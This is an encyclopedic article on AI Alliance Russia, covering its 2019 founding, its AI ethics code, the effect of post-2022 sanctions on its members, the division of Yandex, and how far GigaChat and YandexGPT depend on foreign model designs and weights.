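# AI Alliance Russia after 2022: sanctions, technological sovereignty and domestic language models

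## The Alliance before the war, 2019 to February 2022

AI Alliance Russia (the Alliance) is an association of large Russian companies that promotes the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in business, education and research, and represents its members on AI policy. Six organisations founded it in November 2019: the bank Sberbank, the internet companies Yandex and Mail.ru Group (now VK), the oil producer Gazprom Neft, the mobile operator MTS and the Russian Direct Investment Fund (RDIF), a sovereign wealth fund. Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior Sberbank executive, chairs its supervisory board. The Alliance has no connection with the AI Alliance, an international group for open AI development that IBM and Meta launched in December 2023.

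The Alliance's members lost many of their foreign suppliers, investors and partners because of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Two members, Sberbank and Yandex, have since built Russia's best-known language models, GigaChat and YandexGPT. Most public information about the Alliance comes from the Alliance itself, its members and TASS, the Russian state news agency. Few outside accounts cover its early years, and the most detailed one is unflattering.

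### Founding and money

Herman Gref, Sberbank's chief executive, announced the Alliance on 8 November 2019 at AI Journey, Sberbank's annual AI conference. In TASS's *Russian majors to create AI alliance, says Sberbank CEO*, Gref described an open consortium for companies of any size, with the Ministry of Economic Development in charge of the topic and Deputy Prime Minister Maxim Akimov as its partner in government. The founders signed their agreement at the same conference, a few weeks after President Vladimir Putin approved a national AI strategy running to 2030. East-West Digital News, citing the newspaper Vedomosti, reported that the Alliance would not be a legal entity and would set up partnerships, companies or funds as projects needed them.

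Sberbank's main contribution was political standing. *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Petrella, Miller and Cooper, 2021) describes how the government had the bank draft the national AI roadmap, then the national strategy, and then the federal project to carry out the strategy. Yandex was the larger technology company and had run a voice assistant, Alice, since 2017, but Petrella and colleagues attribute its secondary role in national planning to its poor relations with the Kremlin.

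The other four members offered narrower contributions. East-West Digital News reported that MTS could supply anonymised data on its 78 million customers, and that Mail.ru Group could use new tools in its social networks, games and online shops. Gazprom Neft was the only industrial company. According to TASS's *Gazprom Neft becomes first industrial company in AI alliance*, the company credited an AI prospecting system with extra output at a field in Yamal, in the Russian Arctic, and planned to halve the time its fields took to yield their first oil. RDIF was to raise money and take Russian products abroad.

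The Alliance became a legal entity in 2020. BlackSeaNews' *AI Alliance Russia (Alliance)*, an entry in a Ukrainian sanctions database, gives a state registration number beginning 1-20-77. In Russian numbers of this type, 20 stands for the year 2020 and 77 for Moscow. By 1 December 2020 the council had held its first meeting since the registration, according to AI Alliance Russia's *Конкурс для школьников, тренажеры по искусственному интеллекту, программы для вузов* (2020), a press release about its education work.

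Kirill Bulatov, then the director, told TASS in November 2020 that the association took no money from the state and that its budget came entirely from its members. AI Alliance Russia keeps a summary of the interview on its website. A year earlier, the founders had said they did not intend to ask for money from the state budget.

Bulatov's rule probably meant only that the members paid for the association's own work. Some of their money came indirectly from the state. RDIF is a state fund, and Gazprom Neft belongs to the state-controlled gas company Gazprom. The Finance Ministry owns half of Sberbank, according to *The Kremlin*, a survey of Russian AI companies by the Indian think tank Gateway House. Members also took part in state programmes. A Russian government document, translated into English by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mentions the Alliance alongside the AI measures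 that Sberbank and RDIF were carrying out under the state roadmap. Petrella and colleagues report that, as of February 2020, the roadmap was to cost 244 billion roubles, of which the federal budget would provide 91 billion and Sberbank 112 billion. Sberbank planned to spend almost half of its share on AI for its own business.

### What the Alliance did

Bulatov gave the association six areas of work: education, regulation, contact between companies, sharing working AI projects, investment, and data analysis. Education progressed the most in the first year. According to the Alliance, Gazprom Neft and other members studied more than 600 degree programmes at 80 Russian universities and drew up skill profiles for six jobs, including data engineer and AI project manager. The members also made teaching software for schools. One module, for sixth-year geography lessons, showed pupils how mathematical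 models forecast the weather.

AI Russia Works, an online library of successful AI projects for companies, opened in November 2020 with about 40 cases, each checked by experts from the member companies. An annual prize followed in June 2021, with more than 120 entries. The investment arm, AI-Hub, was a platform to connect developers with clients and investors. *Russia’s AI Alliance launches training programs, contests and an investment platform*, a report by the Russian software association RUSSOFT on a March 2021 board meeting, adds that the platform would be open to foreigners and that the Alliance planned a library of Russian and foreign datasets. AI Alliance Russia reported in December 2020 that experts from MTS were leading the work on data, which aimed to develop common methods for describing, collecting and labelling the datasets that train and test AI.

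Petrella and colleagues saw "little visible cooperation" among the members and credited the Alliance with only one success, lobbying for regulatory sandboxes (legal regimes that let companies test new technology under relaxed rules). But they finished their article in November 2020, just as the library opened and before the prize and the investment platform existed, so their verdict is fair only for the first year.

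Nearly all the evidence for the period after that comes from the Alliance itself, and some of it is open to doubt. In December 2020 the Alliance expected more than 10,000 schoolchildren from 50 countries to enter its international AI contest. Four months later it claimed 10,000 participants from 50 countries. The forecast may have been accurate, but the match is close enough that the figures need outside confirmation.

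### The Code of Ethics

The Alliance's best-known product before the war was an ethical code for AI. President Putin called for such a code in December 2020 and wanted businesses and professionals to help write it. On 26 October 2021 the Alliance's six members and a group of other organisations signed the Code at a forum in Moscow. TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia* credits it to the Alliance, the government's Analytical Center and the Ministry of Economic Development. CNA (2021), an American research organisation that follows Russian AI, also described joint drafting, but its headline credited the Analytical Center. In its own announcement, the Alliance calls the Code its work and lists the ministry, the Analytical Center and the Presidential Administration as supporters. Sergey Kiriyenko, first deputy head of that administration, and Deputy Prime Minister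 Dmitry Chernyshenko attended the signing.

AI Alliance Russia's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2021) covers civil uses of AI only, and only matters that Russian law did not yet regulate. Its principles resemble those of other AI codes of the time:

- Human rights and freedoms come first, and developers should not build systems that deliberately weaken people's ability to think and decide for themselves.
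- Developers should check that their data and algorithms do not intentionally discriminate.
- Precautions should grow with the risk, and in critical uses an independent party may assess it.
- A person or a company, never the system, answers for the consequences.
- Developers should give users truthful information about what a system can do and where it fails.

A few provisions are more specific to Russia. "Strong" AI, meaning universal systems, should be under state control. Developers should help create a "national school" of AI, with Russian repositories of software libraries and models and Russian development tools. The Alliance's programme thus included building a domestic stock of AI technology before the sanctions of 2022 made it urgent.

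The code's wording is firmest on duties that the law already imposed, such as protecting personal data, and softer on newer questions. Developers are only "encouraged" to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and only where the exchange affects users' rights or critical areas of their lives. Ludmila Bogatyreva of the Russian agency Polylog objected to this vagueness in TASS's *Code of AI ethics does not contain exact technology definitions*, published in August 2022. She cited a clause saying that humans should be able to cancel an AI system's decisions where "reasonably applicable", which gives no criteria for what is reasonable. Bogatyreva thought that the market needed clear regulation more than general guidelines.

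Enforcement is weaker still, because the Code contains no penalties and no procedure for expelling anyone. The largest companies in the field therefore helped to write, sign and administer rules they could break without penalty. Joining is voluntary, but there is a mild inducement, since membership "may be taken into account" when an organisation seeks support measures. A signatory applies to a commission, whose secretariat the Alliance runs, and should, if possible, appoint an ethics officer within two months.

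Besides the Alliance's six members, the first signatories of the AI ethics code included the state nuclear company Rosatom, the telecoms company Rostelecom, the security firm InfoWatch, the property platform Cian and the Skolkovo technology centre. HSE University, whose experts worked on the text, also lists several universities and research institutes, among them the Kurchatov Institute. According to TASS's *Over 100 organizations will sign Code on AI ethics*, Chernyshenko promised more than 100 signatories by the end of the year. Two weeks later, after eight more organizations had joined at AI Journey, the Alliance counted about 30 signatories.

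HSE University reports that at the October 2021 forum, Tatyana Matveeva of the Presidential Administration argued that the Code would also let Russian developers enter international markets with confidence and win acceptance there.

### Foreign partners, capital and chips

The Alliance met foreign companies and academics at the AI Journey conference. By the Alliance's count, the 2019 conference drew about 9,000 participants and more than 150 speakers. Dang Wenshuan, chief strategy architect of the Chinese company Huawei, gave a keynote, and the company showed its Ascend AI processors (Huawei, 2019). Academics from the European Union also took part. *From Behavioural to Cognitive Modeling in Recommender Systems* (2019), a notice from the Slovenian university faculty UP FAMNIT, reports that its researcher Marko Tkalčič gave a keynote and that Putin visited the event.

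RDIF's foreign funding is harder to establish. In May 2019 the fund reported that it had raised $2 billion from foreign investors for Russian AI companies, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Raises $2Bln for Investment in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). RUSSOFT's *Foreign money may support Russian AI* (2019) describes the investors as sovereign funds and corporations from the Middle East and Asia, and mentions the United Arab Emirates. East-West Digital News later wrote that the money came from Russian as well as foreign sources. Each report's figure comes from RDIF and refers to money raised, not money spent. RDIF did have foreign partners. Gateway House lists the Japan Bank for International Cooperation, the Kuwait Investment Authority and Mubadala of Abu Dhabi among its former co-investors. RDIF and China Investment Corporation, a Chinese state fund, also planned a joint research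 fund of at least $1 billion for AI, new materials and space technology, with each providing half, according to East-West Digital News' *Russian sovereign fund agrees $3 billion high-tech investment partnerships with Middle East*.

Yandex had the deepest Western ties. Its parent, Yandex N.V., was a Dutch company whose shares had traded on Nasdaq since 2011. The listing allowed investors anywhere to buy shares in Russia's leading AI developer, and Yandex could pay its engineers in dollar-priced shares. The structure also put the Russian business under a company subject to Dutch and EU law.

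All of them relied on foreign hardware. Sberbank launched Christofari, a supercomputer it had developed with the American chip designer Nvidia, in the same week the Alliance was founded. It was the most powerful supercomputer in Russia and the seventh most powerful in Europe, according to bne IntelliNews' *Sberbank to create AI alliance, launches supercomputer* (2019). Sberbank planned to rent out time on it. Petrella and colleagues expected Russia to keep relying on American, Taiwanese and South Korean semiconductors, because its own electronics industry was small and worked mostly for the military.

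### Sanctions, sovereignty and language models

Western governments could restrict these ties mainly through blocking sanctions and export controls. Blocking sanctions freeze the assets of a listed person or organisation and forbid others to deal with it. A bank under American blocking sanctions loses access to dollar payments, and its foreign partners usually leave to avoid the risk of penalties. Export controls forbid the sale of particular products, such as AI chips, to a country, or require a licence for it. American controls can also cover chips made in Taiwan or South Korea with American technology.

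Before 2022, the Alliance's members faced only milder sanctions. The US and EU had limited long-term borrowing by Sberbank and Gazprom Neft since Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, but Sberbank was still able to build a supercomputer with Nvidia.

Russia has responded to this exposure by pursuing what officials call technological sovereignty, meaning domestic control of critical technologies without dependence on foreign suppliers. This aim predates the war. In December 2020, *The Outsider*, published by the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), described Russia as trying both to profit from technological interdependence and to protect itself from it.

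What sovereignty means for a language model depends on how the model works. A language model is a program that takes text, calculates how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The calculation uses the model's weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that hold what the model has learned. In training, the developer runs very large amounts of text through the model, and after each batch an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to make the words that actually came next more probable. Training a large model takes thousands of AI chips and weeks or months, far more than using the finished model requires.

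Some developers keep their models' weights private and sell access over the internet, which they can withdraw from a customer or a whole country. Others publish open weights, which anyone can download, run on their own machines and train further. The developer cannot take these copies back, so a company that loses its chip supplier to sanctions can still build on a foreign model.

### The position in February 2022

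The Alliance's last published list of members before the war, from November 2021, has the same six names as the founding agreement. The Alliance had one code of ethics, with a few dozen signatories at the last count. Ownership of its members had already begun to shift towards the state. Gateway House reports that in December 2021 the businessman Alisher Usmanov sold his stake in VK's controlling company to the insurer Sogaz, which left two firms linked to Gazprom with 68% of that company. Four of the six members were then under state ownership or control, while Yandex and MTS remained private. All six could still work with Western companies, Yandex's shares traded in New York, and Russian banks could order Nvidia's chips.

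## Sanctions, the sale of Yandex and new members, 2022 to early 2025

The war cut most of the Alliance members' ties with Western banks, investors and suppliers. By the summer of 2022, the United States had blocked Sberbank and RDIF, Nasdaq had stopped trading Yandex's shares, and tens of thousands of IT workers had left Russia. The Alliance still grew from six companies in January 2022 to 17 in March 2025, and there is no good evidence that any founder left.

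### Sanctions on the members

Sberbank was the first member company the United States sanctioned. On 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion, the U.S. Treasury (2022) gave American banks 30 days to close Sberbank's correspondent accounts, which a foreign bank needs to make dollar payments. Four days later the Treasury sanctioned RDIF and, separately, its chief executive, Kirill Dmitriev. It imposed full blocking sanctions on Sberbank on 6 April. Britain also froze the bank's assets, according to RMA's *New U.S. Sanctions Target Sberbank and Alfabank* (2022).

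The April measure named 42 Sberbank subsidiaries, among them the IT firm Sberbank Technologies. It also covered companies it did not name, because the U.S. Treasury blocks any entity in which a blocked company or person owns 50% or more. Sberbank therefore could not avoid the sanctions by setting up a new AI subsidiary. On the same day, President Joe Biden banned new American investment in Russia, which affected every member of the Alliance, including those not on the sanctions list.

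The 50% rule also makes it important whether a government sanctions a company or a person. Under American rules, sanctions on a manager do not block the company, and sanctions on an owner do so only if blocked people together own at least half of it. Banks and suppliers may stop working with the company anyway.

| Date | Company | Who was named | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2022 | VK | Vladimir Kiriyenko, chief executive | US: blocking sanctions |
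| 24 February 2022 | Sberbank | The company | US: closure of correspondent accounts |
| 28 February 2022 | RDIF | The fund and, separately, Kirill Dmitriev | US: blocking sanctions |
| 9 March 2022 | Uralchem | Dmitry Mazepin, owner and chief executive | EU: asset freeze |
| 6 April 2022 | Sberbank | The company and 42 subsidiaries | US: blocking sanctions; UK: asset freeze |
| 13 April 2022 | MTS | Vladimir Yevtushenkov, founder of its parent company, Sistema | UK: asset freeze |
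| 2 June 2022 | Severstal | The company and, separately, its main shareholder, Alexey Mordashov | US: blocking sanctions |
| 21 July 2022 | Sberbank | The company | EU: asset freeze |
| 25 February 2023 | T-Bank (then Tinkoff Bank) | The company | EU: asset freeze |
| 20 July 2023 | T-Bank (then Tinkoff Bank) | The company | US: blocking sanctions |
| 10 January 2025 | Gazprom Neft | The company | US: blocking sanctions; UK: asset freeze |

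The table lists only major American, British and EU steps, so a government may have sanctioned a company that does not appear in it. VK's Kiriyenko is the son of Sergey Kiriyenko, the Kremlin official who attended the signing of the Code of Ethics in 2021.

US sanctions quickly disrupted the technology of Severstal, a steelmaker. Interfax's *U.S. adds Mordashov and family members, Severstal, Nordgold to sanctions list* reports that Washington gave Severstal's partners until 31 August 2022 to wind up their dealings with it. But according to SteelOrbis' *US sanctions Severstal chairman Mordashov* (2022), the company lost access to its American software almost immediately, including programs it needed to run production, and Mordashov thought it had two to three years to arrange replacements. Severstal joined the Alliance less than six months later.

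### The departure of IT workers

Many people who might have built replacements were leaving Russia. In March 2022 the Russian Association of Electronic Communications, an industry group, estimated that 50,000 to 70,000 IT workers had left. The group said sanctions had cut these workers off from technologies they needed for their jobs, which they could keep using only by moving abroad (Vanian, 2022, *Invading Ukraine has upended Russia's A.I. ambitions*). Gateway House puts the number of technology professionals who have left since 2022 at more than 100,000.

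Both figures are rough. They cover all IT staff without counting AI specialists separately, and they do not show how many people later returned or kept working for Russian employers from abroad. The state responded to the departures within weeks, with a presidential decree in March 2022 that offered the IT industry tax exemptions and federal money.

Russian AI researchers also risked losing their main foreign collaborators. Vanian, citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that they wrote 911 AI papers with American co-authors in 2021 and 304 with Chinese ones.

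The economist Kiselev (2026) argues in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* that the war, sanctions and emigration together widened Russia's technological gap with other countries. Kiselev's example from the Alliance is VK, whose shares lost more than 80% of their value in five years despite state support and little competition. The size of the fall does not show how much of it was due to the war, sanctions, emigration or VK's own management.

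### The division of Yandex

Yandex had more to lose than the other members, because its Russian business belonged to a Dutch company whose shares traded in New York. Nasdaq halted trading in those shares on 28 February 2022, and the shares lost much of their value as pay for engineers. Elena Bunina, who ran the Russian company, resigned in April and moved to Israel.

In June 2022 the European Union sanctioned Arkady Volozh, Yandex's founder, accusing the company of promoting state media in its search results and demoting content critical of the Kremlin. The EU did not list Yandex itself in that measure, but Volozh resigned as chief executive and left the board. In August 2023 he publicly condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine as "barbaric", and the EU removed him from its list in March 2024.

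Yandex got rid of the business that had caused the most political trouble. In September 2022 it transferred its news service, the blogging platform Zen and the yandex.ru home page to VK in exchange for the food delivery company Delivery Club. Yandex and VK both belonged to the Alliance, so the services stayed within it, but a widely read news feed passed from a company with foreign shareholders to one controlled by firms linked to Gazprom.

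The larger separation took until 2024. In February the Dutch parent agreed to sell all its Russian businesses, and it completed the sale in July for about $5.3 billion. Russia required sellers from countries it considered "unfriendly" to accept a discount of at least 50%, so the parent received no more than half of the assessed market value. The buyers were a group of Russian investors:

- Yandex's senior managers, with 35%
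- Alexander Chachava, a technology investor, with 25%
- Pavel Prass, with 15%
- the oil company Lukoil, with 15%
- Alexander Ryazanov, with 10%

Some observers suspect that the named investors hold their stakes on behalf of others.

The Dutch company kept the businesses outside Russia and took the name Nebius Group. These included a cloud computing service for AI with a data centre in Finland, the self-driving car developer Avride, the data-labelling company Toloka and an online school, TripleTen. Nasdaq resumed trading in Nebius shares in October 2024. In 2025 Nebius signed an agreement worth billions of dollars to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Kiselev argues that no company based in Russia could have won such a contract, because of sanctions and because foreign clients would not want Russian state agencies to have access to their data. The comparison is fair but incomplete,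 because Nebius also began with $2 billion or more from the sale, which a new Russian company would not have had.

The Alliance kept the Russian Yandex, with its search engine, voice assistant and YandexGPT models. It lost the connection to the Dutch parent, the foreign shareholders and the staff who had emigrated or gone to Nebius. There was more continuity in personnel. Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director for AI development, sat on the Alliance's supervisory board and became chair of its new Science Council in February 2024, the month the parent announced the sale.

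Skoltech (2024), a Moscow research university, names eight members of the council, including Krainov. Three held Skoltech posts: Alexander Gasnikov, who was also rector of Innopolis University, Ivan Oseledets, director of the AIRI research institute, and Evgeny Burnaev. The Alliance chose research supervisors whose students had published at the world's major AI conferences, so two years into the war it still picked its scientific advisers by an international standard. The council was to gather the research community's views on AI policy, recommend support for research and build ties with business and foreign scientists. Two months later the Alliance was working on a database of Russian AI publications. Vedyakhin, the Alliance's chairman, said the state, businesses and institutes had no statistics on what Russian AI researchers published.

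### New members

The Alliance still had its six founders on 25 January 2022, when it listed them in an announcement about university courses. Five companies joined on 24 November 2022 at the AI Journey conference: Sibur (petrochemicals), Uralchem (fertilisers), Rusagro (food and farming), Severstal (steel) and Samolet (housing). Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko attended the ceremony. All five companies also signed the Code of Ethics at the conference, some through subsidiaries.

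T-Bank, a large online bank, joined on 20 August 2024. Interros, the group of the sanctioned billionaire Vladimir Potanin, had taken it over after the invasion. According to Gateway House, the bank's founder, Oleg Tinkov, publicly criticised the war and later claimed that pressure from the Putin administration had forced him to sell his 35% stake without a chance to negotiate.

In March 2025 Vedyakhin said that the Alliance had 17 member companies. The six founders, the five companies that joined in 2022 and T-Bank make 12, which leaves five unnamed. Aeroflot was not yet among them, since TASS's *Aeroflot to join alliance of companies in AI industry in 2025* (2025) reported in June that the airline planned to join in the third quarter.

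The count of 12 includes MTS, but it is not clear that MTS was still a member. Skoltech's list of members from February 2024 and the one in T-Bank's announcement from August 2024 both omit it. However, Skoltech's list ends in "and other organizations", and T-Bank's has a similar ending. The Alliance's standard lists were also generally unreliable. AI Alliance Russia's *New organizations have joined the Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*, which covers the conference where the five companies joined, still lists only the original six members at the end.

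There is better evidence that MTS remained. On 13 March 2024, a month after Skoltech's list, the Alliance described MTS AI, the operator's AI subsidiary, as a member company when it signed a declaration on generative AI with Sberbank and Yandex. MTS AI researcher Valentin Malykh sits on the Science Council, and MTS AI calls its parent a co-founder of the Alliance. In September 2024, after T-Bank's list, the Alliance named a team from MTS AI among the developers of its language-model benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). MTS had not left by March 2024 and probably did not leave afterwards. The subsidiary may have taken over the parent's place, which would explain why the parent's name is missing from the lists.

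### Industry clubs and a new director

Most organisations that work with the Alliance do so through industry clubs rather than as members. The clubs bring companies from one sector together with AI developers, researchers and officials. The idea came at least partly from Uralchem, whose chief executive, Dmitry Konyaev, proposed an agribusiness group within the Alliance when the company joined in November 2022. The first club, for agriculture, opened in July 2023.

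Four months later the farm club had an online platform where companies could test agricultural machine-learning models against common measures. The Alliance meant the platform as a pilot for other sectors and said it was carrying out an instruction from President Putin. A healthcare club followed in February 2024 with about 30 participants, including hospitals, research centres and software developers.

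According to Vedyakhin, more than 100 organisations were participating in the clubs by March 2025. AI Alliance Russia's *The AI Alliance serves as a mechanism for accelerating the adoption* (2026) lists six clubs as of July 2026, for finance, agribusiness, transport and logistics, telecommunications and IT, healthcare, and construction. The telecoms club shows that the clubs are also a way to lobby. Rostelecom, the largest state telecoms company, chairs it, and AI Alliance Russia's *AI Alliance and ICT Companies Join Forces to Accelerate AI Adoption* (2026) gives its aim as a unified position for the sector on AI. MTS attended the first meeting, but so did its competitors, so attendance is not evidence of membership.

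The clubs' participation figures come from the Alliance itself and do not show whether taking part led any participants to use AI more or better.

On 24 March 2025 the supervisory board approved Valeria Vorobyova as director. Since 2022 she had run the department for strategic development and innovation at the Ministry of Economic Development, the ministry in charge of AI policy when the Alliance was founded. AI Alliance Russia's *Valeria Vorobyova appointed Director of the AI Alliance* (2025) credits her with overseeing the development of the national AI strategy and the federal AI project, and with leading work on bills, including the one that became the technology policy law of December 2024. Her new tasks were to speed up the use of generative AI in business and to develop the Network, the international grouping launched in Moscow three months earlier.

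Her appointment does not contradict the association's 2020 statement that it took no state money, but it put the official who had overseen the state's AI programme in charge of the body that presented business's views on that programme. Members could expect her to know how the ministry worked, and the ministry could expect her to agree with most of its strategy.

### Why the Alliance grew

Sanctions are one plausible reason for the growth. Membership did not change between 2019 and January 2022, but five companies joined within nine months of the invasion. Severstal had just lost its American production software, so it had reason to look for Russian suppliers and for other companies with the same problem. Artem Petrov, who heads Rusagro's technology subsidiary and sits on the Alliance's supervisory board, later called the national AI strategy a critical step towards technological sovereignty.

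The companies gave different reasons. Uralchem said it wanted to develop AI for farming. T-Bank (2024) listed school contests, teacher grants, courses for managers, open-source models and better benchmarks. Neither announcement mentions sanctions, but this is weak evidence about the companies' motives, because a Russian company has little to gain from publicizing the damage from sanctions, especially at a ceremony with a deputy prime minister.

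The Alliance's activities after 2022 are more informative. Its news from March 2022 to April 2024 covers school olympiads, university rankings, ethics signings, benchmarks and industry clubs. It does not mention joint chip purchases, shared computing centres or common replacements for Western software, though some sign of these would be expected if members had come together mainly to cope with sanctions. The closest item to shared technical development is a July 2023 plan to work on quantum technology, but it was only a plan. Members may have cooperated on sensitive purchases without announcing it, so the lack of such news suggests but does not prove that coping with sanctions was not their main purpose.

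A plan to spread AI into industry explains the choice of companies better than sanctions do. The five that joined in 2022 work in chemicals, fertilisers, food, steel and housing, and would mostly use AI rather than sell it. Samolet builds homes for Russian buyers, so sanctions are a less obvious motive for it. At the same conference, AI Alliance Russia's *AI Alliance has announced its intentions* set out a programme of benchmarks for industry models. Parts of the plan also predate the war. Gref described the Alliance in 2019 as open to companies of any size, and its library of AI projects for businesses dates from 2020.

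Access to government probably also helped attract members. In December 2022 the upper house of parliament passed amendments on public-private partnerships in AI that the Alliance had helped to draft. An industrial company that wanted a say in such laws had a reason to join, whether or not it was under sanctions. The five companies in the first wave signed six days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot boom cannot explain their decision, though it may well have attracted T-Bank.

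On balance, the industrial plan explains who joined and what they did together, while the sanctions may explain why they joined in 2022 and not earlier. Severstal is the only company for which the dates and a specific loss of technology clearly suggest that sanctions played a part, and even that is an inference.

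## How independent the members' language models are, 2023 to 2026

The Alliance's members, not the Alliance itself, build the language models, each with its own staff and computers, and they compete for the same business customers. Sberbank has the best claim to an independent model. It says it trained GigaChat's weights itself, although part of the design comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Yandex, T-Bank and MTS built their main models on the weights of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. All four companies need foreign chips.

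A model's design specifies how many layers it has, how they connect and what each one calculates. A developer that copies only a design still has to do all the training, whereas one that copies weights starts with the results of another company's training and adjusts them with more text. In that case, the original developer has already paid for most of the computing. A model with a borrowed design can still be trained from scratch, which means starting from random weights. Most AI developers reuse published designs, and no supplier can take them back.

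### The national strategy and the MERA benchmark

Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code, became a priority for AI Alliance Russia with the updated national AI strategy of February 2024. The Alliance published its members' comments on the update. Alexey Shpilman of Gazprom Neft welcomed its focus on generative AI and hoped that industry-specific models would one day draw new devices based on a technical specification. Dmitry Markov of MTS AI wanted the strategy updated more often, with mandatory involvement of business and scientists.

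The Alliance's main technical contribution is MERA, a benchmark for Russian-language models with a public ranking on the Alliance's website. Its tasks cover general knowledge, logic, mathematics, programming, reading and ethical judgement. Developers run their models on the tasks and submit the answers, which the site scores against a private key to make it harder for a model to score well by memorising answers.

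Sberbank and MTS AI have a conflict of interest because they help build MERA, the benchmark that ranks their models. Even if nobody leaks an answer, their researchers can influence which skills count, and they know better than outsiders what kinds of task to train for.

The published scores do not show crude favouritism. Jack Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 417* that GigaChat 2 Max came sixth on MERA with a score of 0.67, behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, which makes Claude, found that result believable. He was more suspicious of GigaChat's results on HumanEval, an American programming test, where the open model's score was 0.378 and the closed model's was 0.871.

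A later comparison, in Sberbank's model card for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* (the technical description that comes with a model's weights), is less reassuring. It gives GigaChat 67.3 on MERA and DeepSeek V3.2 61.7, but DeepSeek is slightly ahead on the average of all 15 tests, by 61.0 to 60.1. GigaChat may do well on MERA because Sberbank trained it on more Russian text. But its lead on MERA is larger than on several other Russian-language tests, where the two models are within a point of each other. The scores cannot show whether Sberbank's role in MERA contributed to this difference.

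### GigaChat

Sberbank opened GigaChat to a limited group of testers in April 2023 and to the public that September. It kept its strongest models closed until November 2025, when it began publishing the weights of very large ones.

| Date | Model | Parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | ruGPT-3.5 | 13 billion | Open |
| October 2024 | GigaChat Max | Undisclosed | Closed |
| December 2024 | GigaChat Lite | 20 billion | Open |
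| March 2025 | GigaChat 2 Max | Undisclosed | Closed |
| November 2025 | GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | 702 billion | Open |
| March 2026 | GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | 702 billion | Open |
| July 2026 | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | 432 billion | Open |
| November 2026 | GigaChat 4 | 708 billion | Open |

The large open models use a mixture-of-experts design. Much of each model consists of separate blocks of weights, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token (a word or word fragment). GigaChat 3.5 Ultra has 432 billion parameters but uses 28 billion per token. It therefore needs far less computation than a model of the same size that uses every parameter, but running it still requires enough memory to hold all 432 billion.

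DeepSeek's influence is clearest in GigaChat's design. Sberbank's developers acknowledged that DeepSeek V3 had "inspired" GigaChat, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). The models are also close in size. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token, while Sberbank's model card for *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* lists 702 billion and 36 billion.

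GigaChat 3.5 Ultra also uses multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Attention is the part of a model that refers back to earlier text. It normally stores a large record for every earlier token, and DeepSeek's method compresses those records to save memory. Like DeepSeek V3, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra learns to predict several tokens at once, and Sberbank trained it with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and computation than the usual 16-bit ones.

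In GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, Sberbank replaced some of the attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a kind that needs less computation, which researchers at Nvidia and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had published. It also added steps to keep training stable. By Sberbank's figures, the new model stores about a quarter as much data per token as GigaChat 3.1 Ultra. Sberbank calls the combination "self-designed" in the model card, which is fair, although others designed its main parts.

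There is no good evidence that Sberbank copied DeepSeek's weights. The Moscow Times (2025) wrote that DeepSeek's code was the basis of GigaChat Max, but code can include a model's design without its weights. GigaChat Max came out two months before DeepSeek V3, so it could only have drawn on earlier DeepSeek work. Firstpost's *Russia's uncomfortable advantage in the age of sanctions* describes the language models that Sberbank showed in November 2025 as trained on domestic data, but a company can also train borrowed weights on domestic data. For the next generation, GigaChat 3.5, Sberbank has published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. If these go back far enough, outsiders may be able to check whether training started from random numbers rather than from borrowed weights.

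Sberbank released GigaChat 4 on 26 November 2026, together with a smaller model of 37 billion parameters. According to Vedomosti (2026), experts had estimated the large model's development cost at 4 to 6 billion roubles (very roughly $50 million to $70 million). A promotional release, ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), reports that the model can work through more than a hundred steps unaided. It gives GigaChat 4 a score of 86 in Russian conversation, against 82 for Qwen 3.5, and places it joint first with a DeepSeek model on general tasks. The comparison includes four Chinese models and one French one but omits the leading American models and Kimi, another major Chinese family, so it is not evidence that GigaChat has caught up with the best models.

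### YandexGPT and Alice AI

Yandex had trained large models before the chatbot boom and published the weights of one, YaLM, in June 2022. It launched YandexGPT on 17 May 2023 and added it to Alice, its voice assistant. In October 2024 it released YandexGPT 4, which it offered to businesses for tasks such as sorting emails and analysing CVs. Yandex said the new model could handle about 60 pages of text, four times as much as before.

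The next generation used foreign weights. Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in February 2025, from Qwen-2.5-32B-base, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. In October 2025 the company introduced the Alice AI family, and in December it disclosed that the main language model had started from Qwen3-235B. Yandex wrote in its documentation, quoted by bne IntelliNews, that this took "an order of magnitude less time" than starting from random weights.

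Yandex still did substantial work on these models, training them further on its own data and adapting them to Russian and to its services. But given Yandex's disclosure, that version of Alice AI cannot be called independent of foreign technology, and a disclosure from the company itself is stronger evidence than any outside test.

Yandex's customers also use Chinese models directly. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026), citing the newspaper Kommersant, reports that Yandex's own models processed 54% of the tokens on its business platform in the first half of 2026. Qwen had 21.2%, DeepSeek 13.5% and an open OpenAI model 7.5%. The 54% probably overstates Yandex's independence, since it is likely to include models that started from Qwen.

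In September 2026 Yandex released Alice AI Foundation, which it says it trained from scratch without foreign components. RT's *«Яндекс» создал суверенную языковую модель Alice AI Foundation* (2026), citing Vedomosti, reports that the model has 80 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 18 trillion tokens of text. Yandex published the weights and allows commercial use.

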